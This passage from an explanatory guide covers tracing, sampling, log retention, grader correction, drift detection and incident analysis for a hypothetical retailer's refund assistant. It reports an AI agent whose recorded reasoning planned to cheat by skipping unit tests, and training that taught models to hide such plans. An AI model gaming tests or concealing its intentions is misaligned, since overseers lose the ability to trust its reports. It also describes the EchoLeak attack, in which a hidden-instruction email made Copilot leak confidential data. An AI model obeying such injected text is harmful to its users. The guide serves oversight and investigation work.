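Adoption is growing despite these problems. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports traces following the conventions. Someone still has to write the code that fills in the attributes for each framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes "substantial engineering time". The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work.

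A trace can be missing even though the agent acted. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK discards trace data without showing an error if the server that collects it is unreachable, and the agent keeps running. The retailer can detect such gaps by comparing the number of refunds in its traces with the number in its payment system.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the evidence that would distinguish them. It groups the causes into system factors, such as a badly written prompt; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page; and "cognitive errors", which are visible flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The paper separates information that belongs in an incident report from information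 that developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, including retrieved text and reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as temperature | Change logs, training and evaluation documents, and a secure way to examine the system after a serious incident |
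| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | Each attempted action and its result, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why public information is rarely enough to explain an AI system's failure. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but its public advisories left out details of how Copilot processed such an email. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures could need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs to tell which one occurred.

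The framework is a proposal based on practice in fields such as aviation, and it was applied to EchoLeak using only public information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and warns that collecting information does not in itself reduce risk.

For the coffee machine refund, the retailer would need to add several attributes to the standard ones:

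| Added attribute | Value | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | RA-41 | Which tests apply to this conversation |
| Retrieved text | The exact passage that the model received | Whether the model had the right policy |
| Permissions | Assistant's limit $200; staff member 17 approved $240 | Whether anyone exceeded their authority |
| State before | $0 refunded on order 58213 | Whether a refund was still due |
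| State after | $240 refunded on order 58213 | Whether the money actually moved |
| Join keys | Order 58213, refund 9034 | Which later complaint or payment belongs to this trace |

A trace needs to include the text of the policy document, not just its identifier. If someone edits the returns policy in December, the identifier in a November trace may then lead to the December version.

The state before and after an action matters because a tool's reply can be wrong. Suppose the payment service pays the $240 but times out before confirming. The refund tool reports an error, the assistant tries again, and the customer gets $480. The trace shows one failed refund and one successful one, which looks like a normal recovery. A record of the state before the second attempt would show that the $240 had already gone out.

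The retailer also has to add the customer's identity, preferably as an account code. Anthropic's toolkit labels each event with the credential used to call the model, and that credential belongs to the retailer, so it is the same for every customer.

### Keeping every trace or a sample

Many tracing systems keep only a random fraction of traces to save money. If the retailer keeps a share *s* of its traces, the chance that it keeps at least one of *k* failures is:

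P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

Suppose the double-refund bug occurs in 5 of the week's 100,000 conversations. With a 1% sample, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. To raise that chance to 95%, the retailer would have to keep 45% of all traces. A 1% sample may be good enough for estimating an error rate, but it is nearly useless for answering a particular customer's complaint, because it has a 99% chance of missing that customer's conversation.

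The software often chooses whether to keep a trace at the start of a request, when little is recorded beyond which model the assistant is about to call. It can instead wait until the trace is complete and keep it if it contains something notable, such as a tool error or a second refund on the same order. The second-refund rule would catch all five double refunds. However, the software then has to hold every span until the request ends. If the trigger is a complaint that may arrive a week later, it has to hold everything for a week.

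Sampling triggered by events also distorts estimates. Suppose the retailer keeps every conversation in which the customer disputes the decision, plus a random 1% of the others, and staff then label all the traces it kept:

| Conversations | Number | Wrong decisions | Traces kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Disputed | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,200 |
| Not disputed | 95,000 | 800 | 950 | 8 |
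| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 5,950 | 1,208 (20.3%) |

Anyone who treated the kept traces as typical would report an error rate ten times too high. The correction is to weight each trace by one divided by the probability of keeping it. Disputed conversations count once and the others count 100 times:

estimated wrong decisions = 1,200 × 1 + 8 × 100 = 2,000

This estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on how many errors happen to fall in the 1% sample, and it could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.6%. A purely random sample of 5,950 traces would give a narrower range, about 1.6% to 2.4%. The retailer's current method therefore collects more examples of failures but estimates the error rate less precisely.

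The correction works only if every conversation had some chance of selection and each trace records that chance. Without the random 1%, the 800 undisputed errors would be missing from the records. Many of them are probably refunds that the policy ruled out, because customers have little reason to complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

For this retailer, keeping every trace may be simpler. If a full trace takes 50 kilobytes, a week's conversations take 5 gigabytes and a year's take 260 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for basic cloud storage, storing a year of traces costs about $5 a month. Observability platforms usually charge much more because they index the data for fast searching. The retailer could keep every trace in basic storage and send only a sample to the platform.

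Long agent sessions take more storage to record because each model call includes the history so far. A coding session with 200 calls and an average input of 50,000 tokens adds up to 10 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes of mostly repeated text. A logging system can save space by storing each message once and recording, for every call, exactly which messages the harness sent. Storing only the new messages at each step, without that record, would have hidden the Claude Code bug of March 2026, in which the harness deleted the model's earlier reasoning before each call. The earlier reasoning would still be in the log, and an engineer could easily assume that the model had received it.

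### Retention, redaction and tampering

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement for agents, where complete logs are kept for an initial period and for longer if an investigation begins. They also suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. In those cases, the deployer's own log may be the only record.

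A sensible retention period depends on how late complaints arrive. If nearly all of the retailer's complaints come within 90 days, it could keep full conversations for that long, then delete the text but keep the decision, the configuration number and the join keys. The law may require a longer period.

Redaction removes sensitive details, ideally before the trace is stored, but it can also destroy evidence. For instance, a filter that deletes all dates would remove the purchase date that determines whether a refund was due. Replacing names and card numbers with consistent codes is usually better than deleting them, because an investigator can still tell that two messages concern the same person.

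Turning off content logging doesn't remove all personal data from the logs. Logs exported from Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for office work, still contain users' email addresses, folder paths and error messages. Anthropic warns that these messages can repeat part of the request that caused the error.

An auditor may also want to know whether anyone has edited the log. One common safeguard is a hash chain, which gives each record a hash computed from its own contents and the previous record's hash:

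*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is record *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and H is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes a record from Monday, every later hash stops matching. The retailer could still recompute the whole chain after an edit, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The chain shows only that the records haven't changed since that hash was sent, and they may have been false or incomplete from the start.

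The retailer can delete personal data without breaking the hash chain if it stores conversations separately and puts only a keyed hash of each one in the chain. Deleting a conversation then leaves the chain's records unchanged.

### Privacy and aggregate analysis

Complete traces of customer conversations contain addresses, complaints and sometimes health details, and copying the traces to an outside observability company exposes this information to more people. But strict privacy limits slow investigations, as they did at Anthropic in August 2025.

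*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring that never reads prompts. The design uses short-lived, read-only credentials to check how a company has configured its AI systems. This could show whether the refund assistant's redaction filter is on, but not whether a refund was correct.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses conversations but lets analysts see only groups of them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, then checks the rest for private information.

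This works well for learning what people use a system for. With a tool like Clio, the retailer might notice that gift returns had tripled after a holiday. But the minimum group size would hide the five double refunds, and no analyst could look up the customer who complained. A summary such as "customer asks to return a gift and the assistant declines" doesn't show whether the assistant was right to decline. The model that writes the summaries can also make mistakes, and an analyst who sees only groups can't check them.

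Aggregate analysis can reduce how often people need to read conversations, but the retailer still needs the originals to answer for individual decisions. It could let the whole support team see grouped reports and traces without content, and restrict full conversations to people who enter a complaint number and a reason, which the system logs.

### What recorded reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the coffee machine, the log might contain "Bought 18 days ago, limit is 30 days, so the refund is allowed." This text can influence what the model does next, but so can other parts of its input, including parts the reasoning doesn't mention. The written reasoning may therefore not fully explain the decision.

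Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues that demonstrates the problem. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Similarly, the refund assistant might approve a late return because the customer claimed to know the manager, then justify the approval using the returns policy without mentioning that claim.

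Recorded reasoning is still worth keeping. In tests of one OpenAI agent, the reasoning contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which would have been harder to recognise from the actions alone. But the same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can teach it to hide its plans while still misbehaving, so reasoning that reveals misconduct is stronger evidence than reasoning that appears innocent. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, or none, so the retailer's log should state whether the reasoning is full, summarised or absent.

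Asking the assistant afterwards why it refused a refund is even less reliable. The model that answers has the transcript but no record of the computation that led to the refusal. It can only write a plausible explanation of its earlier words, and a different model with the same transcript could do that just as well.

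## Measuring quality on live traffic and detecting change

Staff can't judge the decisions in all 100,000 of the week's traces, so the retailer has to estimate the refund assistant's error rate from a sample:

1. Write down what counts as a failure.
2. Draw a random sample of conversations.
3. Have people or a model grade each one.
4. Correct the result for the grader's mistakes.
5. Report the estimated error rate with an interval.
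6. Compare it with the forecast made before release.
7. Raise an alarm if the rate has risen by more than chance can explain.

### Grading a random sample

Before release, the retailer defined what counts as a wrong decision. Staff also need rules for unclear cases, such as a customer who gives two purchase dates, and these must match the rules used for the forecast. Two people should grade some of the same conversations. If they often disagree, the measured error rate depends partly on who did the grading.

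The sample has to be random because complaints and ratings come from a self-selected minority of customers. Suppose staff grade 5,000 random conversations in a week and find 100 wrong decisions. The estimated error rate *p* is 2%, and the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of graded conversations. Here it runs from 1.6% to 2.4%, well inside the forecast range of 1.3% to 3%. If staff had found 160 wrong decisions, the estimate would be 3.2% and the interval 2.7% to 3.7%. The estimate would be outside the forecast range but the true rate might not be, so staff should grade more conversations before calling the forecast wrong.

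The fault from earlier, which raises the overall rate from 2% to 2.24%, is much harder to see. It adds about 12 errors to a sample of 5,000, and chance alone often moves the count by 10 in either direction. To compare two periods with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations to grade in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a change of this size, at 80%. For 2% against 2.24%, *n* is about 56,500. At two minutes per conversation, that is a week of full-time work for 47 people.

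If staff grade only the affected conversations, they are comparing error rates of 2% and 32%, and the same formula gives a sample of 21 conversations per period. The formula is crude at such small counts, since 21 conversations with a 2% error rate would contain less than one error on average. With Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, 21 conversations per period give a power of about 72%, and 30 give about 85%.

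So the retailer can find the fault easily if it knows which conversations to check. The random sample of 5,000 already contains about 40 of the affected conversations, with about 13 wrong decisions among them instead of the usual one.

### Correcting a machine grader's mistakes

Many teams have a language model do the grading, because it can grade every conversation. Suppose the retailer's grader flags 80% of wrong decisions, which is its sensitivity, and passes 97% of right ones, which is its specificity. In a normal week it would produce these results:

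| Decision | Flagged as wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actually wrong | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Actually right | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| All | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

The grader's measured error rate is 4.54%, more than double the true rate and outside the forecast range. Nearly two thirds of the conversations it flags contain no error. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 3% of the correct ones produces more flags than the real errors do.

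The retailer can work backwards from the observed rate. Flags come either from wrong decisions that the grader catches or from right decisions that it misjudges:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

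In the example, this is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77, or 2%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. The fault raises the observed rate from 4.54% to 4.72%. This rise is smaller than the true one and harder to detect among the false flags. Detecting it with the same power takes about 203,000 machine-graded conversations per period, or two weeks' worth.

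Even that assumes the retailer knows the grader's exact sensitivity and specificity, when it has to estimate them from conversations that staff have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose staff have graded 1,000 right decisions and 100 wrong ones to test the grader. The corrected estimate would then be 2% give or take 1.4 percentage points, even if the grader had scored all 100,000 conversations. If staff instead graded 5,000 random conversations themselves, they would get 2% give or take 0.4 points without using the grader at all.

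The correction works best when failures are common. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, if 2% of decisions are wrong, correcting a grader's results is better than spending the same staff time on direct grading only if the grader is over 98% accurate on both right and wrong decisions. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders against people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

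The grader in the example is realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The specificity estimate comes from only 94 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be between 91% and 99%. A refund grader with a specificity in that range would wrongly flag between 1% and 9% of good conversations.

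### Combining machine grades with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, starts from the human grades and uses the machine's to make the estimate more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ. For the refund assistant it amounts to:

estimate = staff's rate + λ × (machine's rate on the other conversations − machine's rate on the staff's sample)

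Suppose staff find 2.2% wrong in their sample of 5,000 conversations. The machine flags 4.9% of those conversations but only 4.54% of the rest, so the sample probably contained more bad conversations than usual and the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.33, it becomes 2.2 + 0.33 × (4.54 − 4.9), or about 2.1%. The method is valid even if the machine is badly biased, because the bias affects both machine rates equally and cancels out.

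How much staff time this saves depends on how closely the two sets of grades correlate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that the number of human grades needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between machine and human grades, which is a little over a quarter for this grader. The 56,500 staff grades needed to detect the fault would fall to about 40,800 if machine grades were unlimited, and to about 48,000 with only 100,000 conversations a week to grade.

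The original method sets the weight λ to 1. With this grader, it would need about 90,000 staff grades per period, many more than staff grading alone would need, because the machine's false flags would add more noise than its correct flags would remove.

Prediction-powered inference also needs recent human grades. Suppose the true error rate doubles to 4%, and the retailer combines this week's machine grades with last month's staff grades. With λ still at 0.33, prediction-powered inference would report about 2.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 4%, because it needs only the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. The retailer should probably use prediction-powered inference in weeks when it has fresh staff grades, and the Rogan–Gladen formula in weeks when it doesn't.

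### When the grader itself changes

A machine grader can drift too. If its specificity falls from 97% to 96.8%, the observed error rate rises by 0.20 percentage points, slightly more than the fault would raise it. The retailer would then investigate an assistant that hadn't changed.

Providers replace the models that graders run on, just as they replace other models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on proposals the researchers had picked as test cases, but not clearly stricter on the wider set. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a sensible and specific assessment of each. On code reviews, the same Mistral model's scores still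 separated good work from bad.

The fix depends on how the grader changed. If the new grader is uniformly stricter, the retailer can recalibrate it. If it ranks conversations differently, the retailer needs to regrade the old conversations. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the retailer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to distinguish these cases before anyone relies on the new version.

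*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated scores from the same LLM judge made them more stable but no more accurate. In the same study, one upgrade to the judge model moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five score shifts between versions.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a monitor around such a fixed set, called anchors. People label the anchors once, and the current grader keeps regrading them. Since the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the grader. With 200 anchors and one regrade for every five live items, the monitor detected a real change of grader version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

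Too few anchors can also lead a team to mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product. When Li simulated a harsher grader with the smaller anchor set, the monitor attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the live scores triggered an alarm before the anchors did. Even 200 anchors would be unlikely to reveal a fall in specificity from 97% to 96.8%, so the retailer should also keep the grader's version fixed and record it with the results.

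A grader can become less accurate when the system it grades changes, even if the grader itself stays the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that a perfect grader scores 1 and a random one 0. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying a single correction to both models could make the better one look worse, with an uncertainty interval that excluded the true value. When the retailer switches the refund assistant to a new model, its staff should therefore retest the grader on that model's conversations.

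### Watching the inputs instead

Because grading is slow, many monitoring tools track the inputs, which need no grades. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's share in a reference period, *p*ᵢ, with its share now, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

If gift returns rise from 6% to 20% of conversations, the PSI is 0.14 × ln(20/6) + 0.14 × ln(94/80), or about 0.19. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher is treated as a reason to act.

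These thresholds have no statistical basis, as Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out, because the PSI also depends on the number of categories and the size of the samples. If nothing has changed, its average is roughly

(number of categories − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. With ten categories and 50 conversations a day, compared against a large reference sample, the average is 0.18 with no drift at all. With two categories and 5,000 conversations in each period, a PSI of just 0.0015 is already statistically significant.

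In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from an unchanging set of census records and used a PSI threshold of 0.2. Batches of 50 records triggered a false alarm on all 30 days, while batches of 200 did so on one or two. Maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based measure, rarely gave false alarms at its default settings, but it also missed nearly all the real drift, even when people's ages shifted by 20 years.

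Free text has no ready-made categories, so tools often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If *u* is the average embedding of last month's messages and *v* the average for this week, a common distance is

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

This is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. The scale has no fixed relation to failures, so somebody has to choose a threshold. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), an embedding-based monitor for agents, set its threshold using 100 synthetic prompts, which may not resemble a particular company's traffic.

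The bigger problem with all these measures is that a change in what customers ask often has little to do with whether the answers are right:

| What happens | PSI for the types of return | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coats rise from 10% to 30% of returns, and the assistant handles them as well as other items | 0.27 ("significant") | Stays at 2% |
| Gift returns rise from 6% to 20% | 0.19 ("moderate") | Rises from 2% to 3.2% |
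| The retailer shortens its return window, but the assistant keeps quoting the old one | About 0 | Rises |
| The fault affects 0.8% of conversations | About 0 | Rises from 2% to 2.24% |

An embedding distance would probably miss the last two changes as well, since customers would be sending the same messages as before.

Experiments with images also show that how serious a change looks may not match the harm it causes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered pictures of handwritten digits in several ways before passing them to a classifier. Moving the digits sideways looked the least serious to a human eye, but it was the only change that consistently caused harm.

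Input measures can still help staff decide what to grade. *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then having people label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the assistant does badly on those, the drift is probably harmful. The retailer can't use these conversations to estimate its overall error rate, though, because they were chosen for being unusual.

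### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

Repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces false alarms, as with the hourly endpoint checks. Even if the retailer tests a fresh sample only once a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Rerunning a standard test as data accumulates also produces false alarms. When Li rechecked a grader after every new observation, a standard test gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

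A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for repeated checks. It keeps a running score that rises on bad days and falls on good ones, but never drops below zero. Suppose staff grade 100 random conversations a day. They normally find about two wrong decisions, and the retailer wants to know quickly if that rises to six. A natural choice is to subtract four, halfway between the two:

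score today = max(0, score yesterday + wrong decisions today − 4)

The retailer raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. In this example, the error rate jumps to 6% on day 4:

| Day | Wrong decisions out of 100 | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 (alarm) |

Three bad days in a row are conclusive here, although no single day is. With these settings, the method takes 2.6 days on average to detect a rise in the error rate to 6%. If the rate stays at 2%, the method raises a false alarm about once every 680 days. Without the limit at zero, a long run of good days would build up a large negative score, which a new fault would take weeks to cancel.

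This chart would not be much use for detecting the small fault, because at an overall rate of 2.24% it would take about 300 days on average to raise an alarm.

A lower threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to look for growing unfairness in models that predict patients' risks. At one setting, CUSUM caught 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and gave 27 false alarms. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold, because the right one depends on the population and on how many false alarms an organisation can tolerate. The retailer's real error rate will also vary somewhat from week to week, as Williams and colleagues found with ChatGPT, so the retailer should test its threshold on several months of its own data.

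Even a well-tuned CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. Other methods limit the chance of ever giving one, however often someone checks. They can be understood as a gamble in which the retailer starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the error rate has risen, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If the error rate hasn't risen, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) applies to monitoring. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a change.

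Li used this approach for the anchors and compared it with Page–Hinkley, which is closely related to CUSUM. Both kept false alarms within the chosen limit. On one dataset, the betting method detected a real change in grader version in 97% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8%, so the extra mathematics can be worthwhile when the change is small.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same idea to build a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once. Their method raises an alarm only when the lower end of the current interval is above a limit chosen in advance. The retailer could set that limit at 3%, the top of its forecast range, so that a harmless change in its customers' requests would not trigger an alarm.

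### Searching for the affected segment

The retailer will catch a fault that affects 0.8% of conversations much sooner if it separately tracks segments such as product types, payment methods, languages or prompt versions. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whereas a monitor that tracked each topic separately often did.

Suppose staff grade ten conversations a day from a segment with a normal error rate of 2%, and run a CUSUM that subtracts 1 each day and raises an alarm at 3. If the error rate jumps to 32%, the alarm goes off after about two days on average, while false alarms occur about once in 40 years if the rate stays at 2%. Tracking 20 such segments takes 200 grades a day, which is less than seven hours' work at two minutes each, and gives a false alarm about once every two years. A segment with a higher normal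 error rate, such as gift returns at 10%, would need different settings.

Monitoring by segment works well only if the fault matches a segment that somebody chose, a limitation that *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) also notes. Suppose the fault affects only a tenth of the conversations in the closest segment. That segment's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and detecting the change requires grading about 585 conversations in each period, compared with 21 when the fault matches the segment.

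The alternative is to search every combination of recorded details, but this produces many false positives. With ten details that can each take five values, there are 50 single-value segments, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 combinations of three. Testing every combination of three at the 5% level would flag about 750 of them even if nothing had changed.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 200 segments, each test would use a threshold of 0.025%, which raises the number of conversations needed per period from 21 to about 54. This stricter test would still easily detect the fault, though it might miss a milder one. If a segment normally has a 2% error rate, the chance of 13 or more errors in 40 conversations is less than one in a trillion.

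The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ba recommends for monitoring many inputs at once, is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the flagged segments below a chosen level, such as 5%. The retailer sorts its 200 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with a threshold of 0.05 × *k*/200. It finds the largest *k* whose *p*-value is no higher than its threshold and flags the first *k* segments. If the three smallest *p*-values are 0.00001, 0.0004 and 0.002, and the rest are above 0.05, the retailer flags two segments, because 0.0004 is below 0.0005 but 0.002 is above 0.00075.

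Analysts often think of new segments as they go, so they don't know in advance how many tests they will run. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) handles this with alpha-investing. The analyst starts with a small allowance of false-alarm probability, uses some on each test and gets more whenever a test result is statistically significant.

Whichever method the retailer uses, staff should grade a fresh sample from each flagged segment before anyone acts on the result. They can't use the original sample to confirm a pattern they found in it. If 200 unchanged segments produce ten false positives at the 5% level, retesting those ten on new conversations at the same level would flag none of them about 60% of the time.

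## Finding the cause of a failure

An alarm shows that the refund assistant is making more mistakes, but not why. Staff can look for the cause in seven steps:

1. Grade fresh conversations to confirm that quality has fallen, and check that the grader hasn't changed.
2. Find the group of conversations in which the failures concentrate.
3. List everything that changed shortly before the failures began.
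4. Write down several possible causes, and what else should be true if each is correct.
5. Replay some of the affected conversations to see whether the failure happens again.
6. Undo one change at a time and compare the failure rates.
7. Repair the fault, then test the repair on recorded failures and on live traffic.

Each step of the investigation gives stronger evidence about the cause. If failures begin just after a change, the two are correlated, but something else may have changed on the same day. If a replay ends in the same wrong decision, staff have reproduced the failure and can study it, but the replay still includes all the possible causes. To show that a change caused the failures, staff have to undo that change alone and see the failure rate fall.

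### Tracing the fault in the refund assistant

Suppose the fault that affects 0.8% of conversations occurs in the longest ones, which the harness summarises to save space. In the week the fault appeared, an engineer shortened the summaries on Monday, the endpoint probes detected a change at the provider on Wednesday, and a sale began on Friday.

| Possible cause | When errors should start | Where they should appear |
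|---|---|---|
| Shorter summaries | Monday | Only in summarised chats |
| The provider's change | Wednesday | Probably in chats of any length |
| The sale | Friday | Mostly in chats about sale items |

To find out when the fault began, staff grade 30 summarised chats from each day. At the old error rate of 2%, they expect about one error every two days, and at 32%, nearly ten a day. They find that the errors start on Monday and occur only in summarised chats. The traces show that most of the wrong decisions followed a summary that left out the purchase date.

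The summaries are now the main suspect, but the provider's change could still have made the problem worse. Staff therefore take 100 long chats at random and replay them with each combination of summary and model:

| Wrong decisions out of 100 | Old summaries | Short summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 2 | 31 |
| New model | 3 | 33 |

The short summaries add about 30 errors with either model, and the new model makes no difference that a test of this size can detect. Staff then keep the short summaries but add the purchase date to each one. If the errors fall back to two or three, the missing date explains the fault.

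The retailer can fill in the top row only if the provider still offers the old model, which is unlikely after an unannounced change. The bottom row alone would still be enough to implicate the summaries.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten changes have 1,024 combinations. If engineers released the changes one after another, they can instead test the version in the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This finds one bad change among 60 in about six tests, but it assumes that a single change caused the failure and that every test result is correct. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of the six is wrong.

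### Why OpenAI's models talked about goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins from users' conversations back to training. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed.

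The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did. If the models had picked up an internet fashion, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly.

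The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins but not why they kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that training was causing the increase. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With help from its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures.

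Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared in tasks with higher scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the reward.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to those without it. This likely happened in part because OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit could end up in the next round of training data. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres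 and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

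The drop in March is good evidence that the Nerdy prompt produced many of the mentions. The evidence that the reward was a cause is strong but less direct. A conclusive test would be to train the same model with and without that reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. A company that rents the model could have counted the mentions of goblins and told the model to stop, but it could not have inspected the rewards.

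### The Codex investigation

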